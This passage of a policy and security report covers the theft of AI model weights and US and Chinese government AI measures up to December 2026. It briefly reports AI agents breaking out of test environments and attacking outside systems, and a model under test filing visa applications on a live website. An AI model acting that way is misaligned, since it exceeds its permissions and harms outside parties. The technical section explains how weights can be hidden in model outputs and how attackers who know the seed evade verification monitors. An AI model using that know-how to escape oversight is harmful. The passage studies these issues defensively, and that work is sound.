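The gain from compression also depends on how the owner stores the weights. If a one-terabyte file already uses 4 bits per parameter, a copy at 1.15 bits is only about 3.5 times smaller, so it takes 27 days rather than 6 to cross a connection of 1 megabit per second.

### Why a public service leaks faster than a closed one

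Brown and colleagues estimate how long a thief would need to take weights from a public AI service by concealing them in its answers:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, E is the data the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of that data that can carry stolen material. The paper describes c as the reduction in size, but its table sets c at 1/32, so c must be the fraction that remains after compression. Entering 32 instead would wrongly imply that compression makes a theft slower.

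The estimate uses a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, chosen to resemble GPT-4. It assumes at most 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, a tenth of which can carry stolen data. The full model would then take 6,000 days to leak, and a copy 1/32 of the size would take about 188 days. If each account also received one image a day, the full model would take 118 days and the smaller copy less than four. The 1/32 copy is smaller than the one that did well on MMLU, so it might be badly damaged.

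A closed site has far fewer users. Suppose that an agency gives the same model to 5,000 analysts, who each receive ten pages of text a day, and that the thief controls every account. With the other assumptions unchanged, the full model would take more than 650 years to leak out, and the compressed copy about 20 years. This protection comes from having few readers, so a company that sells to the public cannot get it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a commenter defending the idea called it "reasonably likely" that a developer's normal outflow is comparable in size to its best model's weights. A cap set just above that outflow would slow a thief much less than a cap at a closed site would.

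Defenders can use compression too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a language model adapted to the topic to compress chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. When they had the model rewrite solutions to competition mathematics problems tersely before compressing them, the solutions shrank to about 4 per cent of their original size. Text generally compresses better than weights, so a site that compresses everything it sends out can set a lower cap on outgoing data without cutting off its users.

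### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls the server that generates a model's answers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text, and a guard who read every answer might not notice. The 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues describes a check that a machine can run instead.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the generator that supplies the random numbers will repeat them exactly if it starts from the same value, called a seed. The site logs every question, answer and seed. A separate trusted server then takes a random sample of the answers, works out which tokens the model would have chosen without tampering, and compares them with the logged answers. Checking takes less computation than writing the answers did, because the trusted server can process a whole finished answer at once. Even without tampering, the tokens will sometimes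 differ, because AI chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The check has to allow for these differences, and a thief can exploit that allowance.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check cut the amount of data a thief could send out to less than 0.5 per cent of what unchecked text would allow, making theft more than 200 times slower. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one. However, they assume the weights cannot be compressed. A thief who could shrink them to a sixteenth of their size would need about 13 days.

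*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that when the attacker also controlled the inputs, the slowdown fell to a factor of between 60 and 118 across six models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

A site also needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. One odd token is weak evidence, so a rule that reacts to every one will eventually flag a server that is leaking nothing. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up the evidence across whole answers and set the alarm so that the chance of ever raising a false one stays below 1 per cent. They tested this on four models of 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, using streams of 250 answers.

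The alarm caught attackers who lacked the seed in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and no honest stream set it off. An attacker who knew the seed often escaped detection. On Qwen3-32B, the alarm caught 6 per cent of the slowest leaks and all of the faster ones. On two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, it caught at most 1.7 per cent of leaks at any speed tested. Those two models were also less consistent in honest use, which made leaks harder to detect. A site should therefore keep the seed away from the server that produces the answers, although an intruder who takes over the whole system may find it anyway.

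Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also turned the 2025 check into an immediate alarm. It went off on nearly every honest stream and missed every attack made without the seed. This is a harsh test of the earlier work, which let each site choose its alarm rule, but it shows how much the check's performance depends on that rule.

The leaks that got through were tiny. At the fastest rate tested on one of the mixture-of-experts models, 250 answers would carry about 270 bytes, far too little to steal a terabyte. But an encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes, and a thief who already has an encrypted drive containing the weights would only need to get the key across the connection.

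### From small models to a guarded site

These experiments all show that the compression and the checks work on open-weight models that run on a modest number of chips. A frontier model may have more than a trillion parameters, and its hardware may produce more or fewer honest disagreements. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that each combination of model and hardware needs its own calibration, using answers from a period when the server is known to be honest. A research site that changes its models every week would have to recalibrate every week. If a saboteur had altered the chips before delivery, there might never have been an honest period to measure.

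The experiments also start after the hardest part of the theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the intruder has already reached the unencrypted weights. Their estimate also leaves out the work of compressing the weights on the victim's machines, which someone might notice. In an enclave that runs only signed code, the thief would first have to get a compression program approved or bypass the signature check. None of the experiments measures how hard that would be.

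A model could also leak without passing through the connection. Brown and colleagues exclude the case of an insider with a USB drive from their analysis, and the 2025 check assumes that nobody steals hardware, exploits stray signals or corrupts the trusted server and its logs. At one gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte to a drive takes less than 17 minutes. A state facility that capped its network at 10 kilobits per second would still need guards to search people at the door.

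Brown and colleagues also tried marking the weights with a hidden label that records where and when a copy left. The label survived retraining on 1.2 million tokens, far fewer than the billion it took to repair their compressed model. They did not test the label against a thief who tried to remove it, and it helps investigators only if they obtain the stolen copy.

### Why a cap does not protect ideas

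The ten-kilobyte note in the table is a hundred million times smaller than the weights. It could hold an explanation of a training method in about 1,500 words and would cross the slower connection in eight seconds. Even the 2,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would need little more than an hour as plain text. These figures illustrate the point in RAND's framework that algorithmic insights have no "size defense".

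Lowering the cap does not solve the problem. A site would have to limit its output to one bit every 100 seconds for the note to take as long to leave as the full weights take at 1 megabit per second. At that rate, a three-kilobyte table of test results would take four weeks to leave, and researchers outside the enclave could hardly work.

Even a few bits can be useful to someone who already has a capable model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested a small model, Haiku, on mathematics, science and programming problems that it had failed but a stronger model, Opus, could solve. Haiku asked Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem and then tried again. With those ten answers, one bit each, it solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

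Much of that gain came from Haiku checking its own work. When it answered its own questions without Opus's help, it did almost as well on several tests. On one set of programming problems, for example, it scored 36 per cent instead of 38. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can carry much expertise. Rinberg and colleagues propose using the same arrangement for defence, with the most capable model sending out only yes-or-no answers while a weaker model outside writes the full text. That would make the weights extremely slow to steal, but a rival could still learn from a single answer which of two training methods works.

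## What the United States has done

The US government treats advanced AI as a target for theft by foreign spies, but so far it has isolated only copies of models that companies trained elsewhere. In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a memorandum, NSM-25, that made tracking foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for US intelligence agencies. In January 2025 his Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

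President Donald Trump has remained concerned about theft. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work that could resist attacks by the most capable states, the attackers RAND assumes at SL5. An order he signed in June 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Several of the order's clauses, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deal with finding and patching software flaws and hiring cybersecurity specialists. Those measures strengthen networks in general but do not isolate the companies that train the models.

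### Finished models on classified networks

In May 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a network with no connection to the internet, for use by US intelligence agencies. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, told Bloomberg that about 10,000 people could in theory get access. The company had worked on the project for 18 months and refitted a supercomputer in Iowa for it. The model could read an analyst's files but could not learn from them, so one user's secrets would not turn up in an answer to another.

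In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists there and at the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models adapted for national security customers. They refuse less often than the public versions when a user shows them classified material.

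In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By May 2026, it had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The eight included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic.

The White House's directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June and replaced Biden's memorandum. According to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*, the directive orders agencies to adopt models from several suppliers quickly and to build much more high-security computing capacity to run them.

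Private firms want to supply that capacity. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan announced on 30 July. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading developers, will run its cloud inside data centres accredited as SCIFs. Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. Constantin writes that a cloud company needs such a partner because the obstacle to this kind of work is clearance, not a shortage of chips.

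All these arrangements protect an agency's questions and documents rather than the model's weights. Microsoft and OpenAI were running the same GPT-4 model for paying customers in 2024, so a spy who wanted its weights did not need to break into an intelligence network.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write contracts that let it use AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop them. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could exploit, or to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel it to cooperate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude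 as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to transition, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. It accepted use of its models for any lawful purpose, but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons.

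Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case continued, finding that officials had probably punished the company for its speech. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

In the lawsuits, the government argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a court statement that the company could not do this. Once a contractor runs Claude on an air-gapped government system, he said, Anthropic cannot access the model, update it or see what users type.

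If he is right, isolation gives the customer firm control of the copy it already has, but not of the next version. An agency that quarrelled with its supplier could keep using its old model for years, but would fall further behind with each new release. The instruction in NSPM-11 to use several suppliers reduces that risk without requiring the state to build its own model.

### Whether any of these programmes trains a new frontier model

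There is no public evidence that any of these projects trains a model from scratch. The Microsoft and Los Alamos systems run finished models, Claude Gov adapts an existing one, and the Pentagon agreements and the CoreWeave plan are presented as ways to deliver AI to agencies. Machines that run models can also train them, so a large enough accredited site could start training later without replacing much of its hardware.

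The Pentagon has considered a step in that direction. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning to let companies train versions of their models on classified data, inside accredited data centres. The companies would be training existing models further, which takes far less computing power than building one from scratch.

Training on classified data would still change what has to be isolated. A model trained on secret satellite photographs might reveal in its answers what American satellites can see, so its weights would be secret and could never go back to the developer. The department would also have to repeat the training whenever it adopted a newer commercial model. In time the government could have its own classified versions of several model families, each still built on a company's work.

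### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and puts the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to build an American Science and Security Platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses. A materials scientist, for example, might have a model propose thousands of alloys, simulate the most promising on a supercomputer and send a few to a robotic laboratory for testing.

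The order required the department to pick at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days. All 17 national laboratories take part. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 outside organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project partly fits. The Department of Energy inherited that project's laboratories, and the White House has again given one department a national goal and short deadlines. The order also requires vetting of users and rules for classified data. But the mission has no single product comparable to a bomb. The department works publicly with competing companies, and much of the mission's output is meant for ordinary science.

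It is also small for a project described as a Manhattan Project. The department's first round of funding, in December 2025, was about $320 million, or about 0.13 per cent of the $244 billion a year in Berg and Ho's estimate. The largest computer planned for the laboratories at the time was Solstice, at Argonne near Chicago, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip has somewhat more than twice the computing power of an H100, so Solstice would have less than 1 per cent of the computing power in Berg and Ho's largest scenario. Nvidia presented Solstice as a machine for open science.

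In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay for a student foreign-policy society, Benson Pham complains that the mission has no way to bring in private companies' money and skill at building on a large scale. The 24 agreements partly address this, but they do not finance power lines or data centres for frontier models. Pham would add a National AGI Consortium modelled on SEMATECH, a partnership of the late 1980s in which 14 chip companies together paid half of a $200 million annual budget and the Defense Department paid the other half. Companies would hold most of the consortium's board seats. It could not develop an AGI product itself, so even Pham, who advocates a national effort, would leave building AGI to competing firms.

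### Testing before release and limits on access

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is the main civilian office for testing AI. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine new models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

The June 2026 order gave the intelligence services a larger role. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes a voluntary review up to 30 days before a model's public release, and says that the National Security Agency will develop classified tests of how well models can hack. According to the post, the White House abruptly cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected even to voluntary review.

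Classified tests have an advantage over public ones, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. But outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good or whether officials reported the results honestly. A company that disputes a result would have to argue with an agency that may not be allowed to explain it.

The government's dealings with companies became more confidential in the summer, after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House on 4 August to end confusion over how Washington would regulate frontier models. Smaller developers were unhappy that the resulting rules stayed private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes the work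 as secret safety measures and reports that lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

Officials have some reason to keep the rules secret, since a published list of safeguards would help attackers look for gaps. But secrecy prevents start-ups that have not seen the rules from following them, and makes it hard for Congress to judge whether they are strict enough. It also gives the companies that helped write the rules an advantage over those that did not. Critics fear that a closed national project would reduce scrutiny, and the secret rules do so to a lesser degree, although the models remain in private hands.

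Companies have set the tightest known limits on who may use a model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 the company withheld it from the public and offered it to about 50 organisations that could use it to repair important software. Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more, because officials worried about security and about whether the government would have enough computing power left for its own use. If the report is accurate, the White House was trying to influence who received a private product, even though it had no licensing law to back it up.

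### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump announced an executive order on what he calls super intelligence and an agreement with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the agreement.

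Signatories of the "Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities" (part of the full title given by MeriTalk, 2026) promise to set up internal controls and to let internal and external auditors assess their safety. The commitment is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

More precise dates came on 3 December, when officials met six of the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so the accord addresses containment. But none of the milestones requires an air gap,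 a cleared workforce or a limit on publication.

The government has one indirect way to enforce such promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a firm that announced an audit and never held one might face a case. It would be much harder to bring a case against a firm that held a weak audit and described it accurately.

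### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

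The group adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and responding to incidents, Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Michael's committee is to design a system for AI developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

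The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study the risks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the study's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

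The Force has made stricter demands of companies than it has the power to enforce. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications on a live government website, the Force said developers must report such incidents at once and repair any harm. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published practices for preparing for incidents the day after the first formal meeting. Those practices are voluntary. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

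The Justice Department announced on 5 November that it had set up its own task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate investigations and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies.

By early December 2026 the Force had apparently not published its recommendations. Its 120-day deadline falls on 1 February 2027 if counted from its creation, or 12 February if counted from the adoption of its charter.

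### What Congress has done

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes several bills and drafts, some with bipartisan support, but no consensus on what a final law should contain.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) highlights a stronger clause, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or even use inside the company after finding that it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the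 secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain disasters. A third bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed.

These proposals would let the state stop a private project, but they do not call for the state to run one. The Sanders bill in particular would block the race to AGI, for which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project in 2024.

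Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trump says more regulation would hurt the United States in its competition with China, so he might veto a strict law. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. A bill that attracts that many Republicans will probably be milder than the Sanders proposal.

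Lawmakers came closer to agreement on chips. The administration has been less protective of them than its talk of theft suggests, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

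In November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Meanwhile, members of both parties, backed by their House leaders, were trying to add stricter chip limits to the annual defence bill. A state that trains its models behind an air gap gains less from the secrecy if its rivals can buy or rent the same hardware.

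### State control or light supervision

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of AGI between late 2026 and 2028, and a supporter of his forecast could see the events of 2026 as early steps. The country's intelligence chief now leads the president's AI task force, the National Security Agency is writing secret tests for commercial models, and the Pentagon threatened an American company with compulsion over its terms of use.

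These cases show that the president can put heavy pressure on AI companies. They are weaker evidence of a move towards a state project, because the companies still own the weights, employ the researchers, pay for the data centres and decide when to begin a training run. Of the measures described here, only the classified deployments put an AI system behind a real network barrier, and each began with a model that a company had already trained on its own machines.

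The administration's other choices also suggest that it is relying on private companies. It dropped the export rule on weights, chose an accord over legislation and approved chip sales to China. Even a government secretly preparing to nationalise AGI development would have little reason to let a rival buy those chips.

The evidence up to December 2026 therefore fits the second reading better, in which private companies develop AI under light supervision and the government intervenes forcefully in particular disputes. This evidence is a poor guide to what the government would do after a confirmed theft of weights or a lethal accident, since American governments have reversed course within weeks in past emergencies. The classified data centres, the cleared contractors and the Pentagon's plans for training on secret data would also make a government takeover quicker than in 2024.

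The first reading would be favoured if Congress paid for a frontier training run inside an accredited facility, or if the government required security clearances for the researchers who know a company's most valuable methods. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would be a smaller change than either, because an official could use it to halt a model but the weights would stay on the company's own machines.

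## What China, Europe and other states have done

No government outside the United States appears to have confirmed a fully isolated AGI project either, but several have raised one or two of the four barriers higher than the United States has. China limits where some of its leading AI staff may travel and is preparing to license exports of its largest models, though its companies still publish them. European armed forces have bought computing systems with no outside network connection. Iran can cut most of its people off from the global internet, and its government has planned an AI service that would keep running during such a cutoff.

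### China's limits on AI staff

The strongest evidence is a published regulation, China's State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* explains that China may bar citizens from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that could endanger national, industrial or technological security. The order sets no time limit on these bans. Officials need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026).

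Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same outlet that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily lose even the order's basic protections. Immigration officials gave the opposite assurance in a report by the state media outlet Global Times, *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

In May 2026, Bloomberg cited unnamed people who said that founders, researchers and executives at Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). Officials reportedly choose people by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. China has long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state firms in this way, but rarely the staff of private companies.

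By September the approvals also covered some spouses and children, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Relatives who stay in China give an engineer abroad a strong reason to come back. This report, like the first, came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so it does not independently confirm the first. The industry ministry did not respond to either report, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list.

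A travel limit mainly prevents foreign companies from hiring Chinese experts. It does much less to stop spying, because an engineer who stays in Beijing can still describe a training method over an encrypted call. The limit also gives ambitious young researchers a reason to emigrate before they become important enough to need permission.

Beijing's concern about losing talent grew after Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase. The *Financial Times* reported that the government barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation.

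### Export licences for the largest models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that passed any one of three thresholds. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the thresholds as 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

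ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) applied the first two thresholds to existing models. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. Four had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Chinese companies often build mixture-of-experts models, which need little training computation for their size. A company could avoid the parameter threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The third threshold would be harder to plan around, because the draft does not name a ranking body and counts such different things as safety, training efficiency and worldwide use.

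The licence would apply to what crosses the border, as the commerce ministry explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Suppose that a company in Hangzhou has a restricted model and a customer in Germany:

- If the customer sends questions to the model over the internet, the company needs no licence.
- If the company installs the model on the customer's own servers, it needs one.
- If it installs the model on servers that it owns in Germany, it can use a simplified procedure such as automatic licensing.
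- If it publishes the weights for everyone, it can also use the simplified procedure, and the published technology then falls outside the controls.

The last two cases make the draft much less restrictive than its list of technologies suggests. The German customer could receive a private copy only through a licensed transfer, but could freely download the same weights once the company had published them. The rule therefore lets the state object before publication, but the licence controls little afterwards. The first case leaves a different gap, because a foreign developer can distil a model from its answers.

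The draft is stricter about knowledge that companies keep to themselves, including unpublished checkpoints, ways to make training more efficient, and methods for keeping clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips working together. Linwei Ding took this kind of knowledge from Google. The draft would ban some exports outright, including large models offered as services after training on "core data", China's most sensitive category of data. Such a model might reveal what it learned from that data, as might a model trained on the Pentagon's secret files.

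None of these licences was in force by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, still described the changes as proposed. Public comment had closed on 15 November. But since 16 October companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting anything on the draft list. ChinaTalk found no such requirement with any earlier revision of the list, and thinks the ministry wants better data before deciding what to license.

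Registration has not stopped publication so far. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a statement from one of the state broadcaster's social media accounts that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases. State media chose to announce these two successes, so they do not show how many other companies waited, changed their plans or gave up.

Earlier, in July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss a stricter idea, limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether open or closed. The report cited three unnamed people. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* advised watching for cases where a company that has always published its best model suddenly withholds one. Even that would be ambiguous evidence of government limits, because Alibaba had already withheld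 its top model, apparently for business reasons.

### Why China still publishes its models

China's record of publishing model weights is the best evidence that it is not isolating its AI. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 had passed Anthropic's best model on a well-known ranking of how well models build web pages. The next day President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

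Publishing their models has brought Chinese companies users they might not otherwise have won. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, found that new Chinese models had 17 per cent of open-model downloads over a year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones (cited in Agarwal, 2025, *Why China's lead in open source AI models is a concern*). Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one person may download a model many times and never use it.

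Foreign governments have also paid for models built on Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's national AI programme helped fund. Outsiders who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

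China cannot take back model weights that have already been released, but it could withhold the next version. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now. The threat would be weaker if American or European companies released open models of similar quality, because developers could switch to them.

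According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers who publish a model's weights usually keep its training data and training code private. This is almost the reverse of the SL5 Standard, which puts its strictest barriers around the weights. The Chinese government could keep a better model secret while companies publish weaker ones, but there is no public evidence that it does.

### Domestic chips and military use

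China has also put up barriers to foreign chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator said it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. That November, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips, and that sites less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign ones.

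President Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 because it wanted them to develop their own chips, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. American licensing records are consistent with this, showing no deliveries by May. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* cites a figure from the research firm IDC that domestic makers held 41 per cent of China's market for AI accelerators, which would leave more than half to foreign designs.

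This policy protects China from an American embargo, and perhaps from tampered hardware, but it slows its AI development. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025, again from unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips. After repeated failures, the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model.

China's armed forces can use domestic models without relying on a secret one. In October 2025, a Reuters review of procurement records found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle for supporting troops that February. Tenders show what units wanted to buy, but neither they nor a maker's demonstration is good evidence that a product works. Since anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, the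 army could run them on a closed network without the company's help.

### Whether China has a state AGI project

The dispute begins with the Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean general-purpose AI, a looser term that would cover many present chatbots. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The statement did not define the phrase, so it could refer either to AGI in the full sense or to an improved chatbot like ChatGPT.

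Some officials and scientists clearly mean the stronger version. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who heads the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China give AGI the status of "two bombs, one satellite", the crash programme that built its nuclear weapons and first satellite. That programme is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project. Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2025 that Wuhan had become the centre of a state-supported route to AGI. Researchers there combine language models with robots and systems that learn from their surroundings. Because they work in known institutes and publish papers, this is evidence of state interest in AGI rather than of a closed project.

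Others think the Chinese government mostly wants AI to be useful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese state race to AGI, and that American talk of one could bring it about. China's main official plan, the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, fits his reading. It measures success by how widely people use AI, much as Chessen and Martell would, and aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

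Yet China may be able to run a secret project in a related field, chipmaking. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine used to print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines. Unnamed sources said the government had directed the work for years, Huawei coordinated it, and one recruit received an identity card with a false name. Some of the sources called the project China's Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to end China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment.

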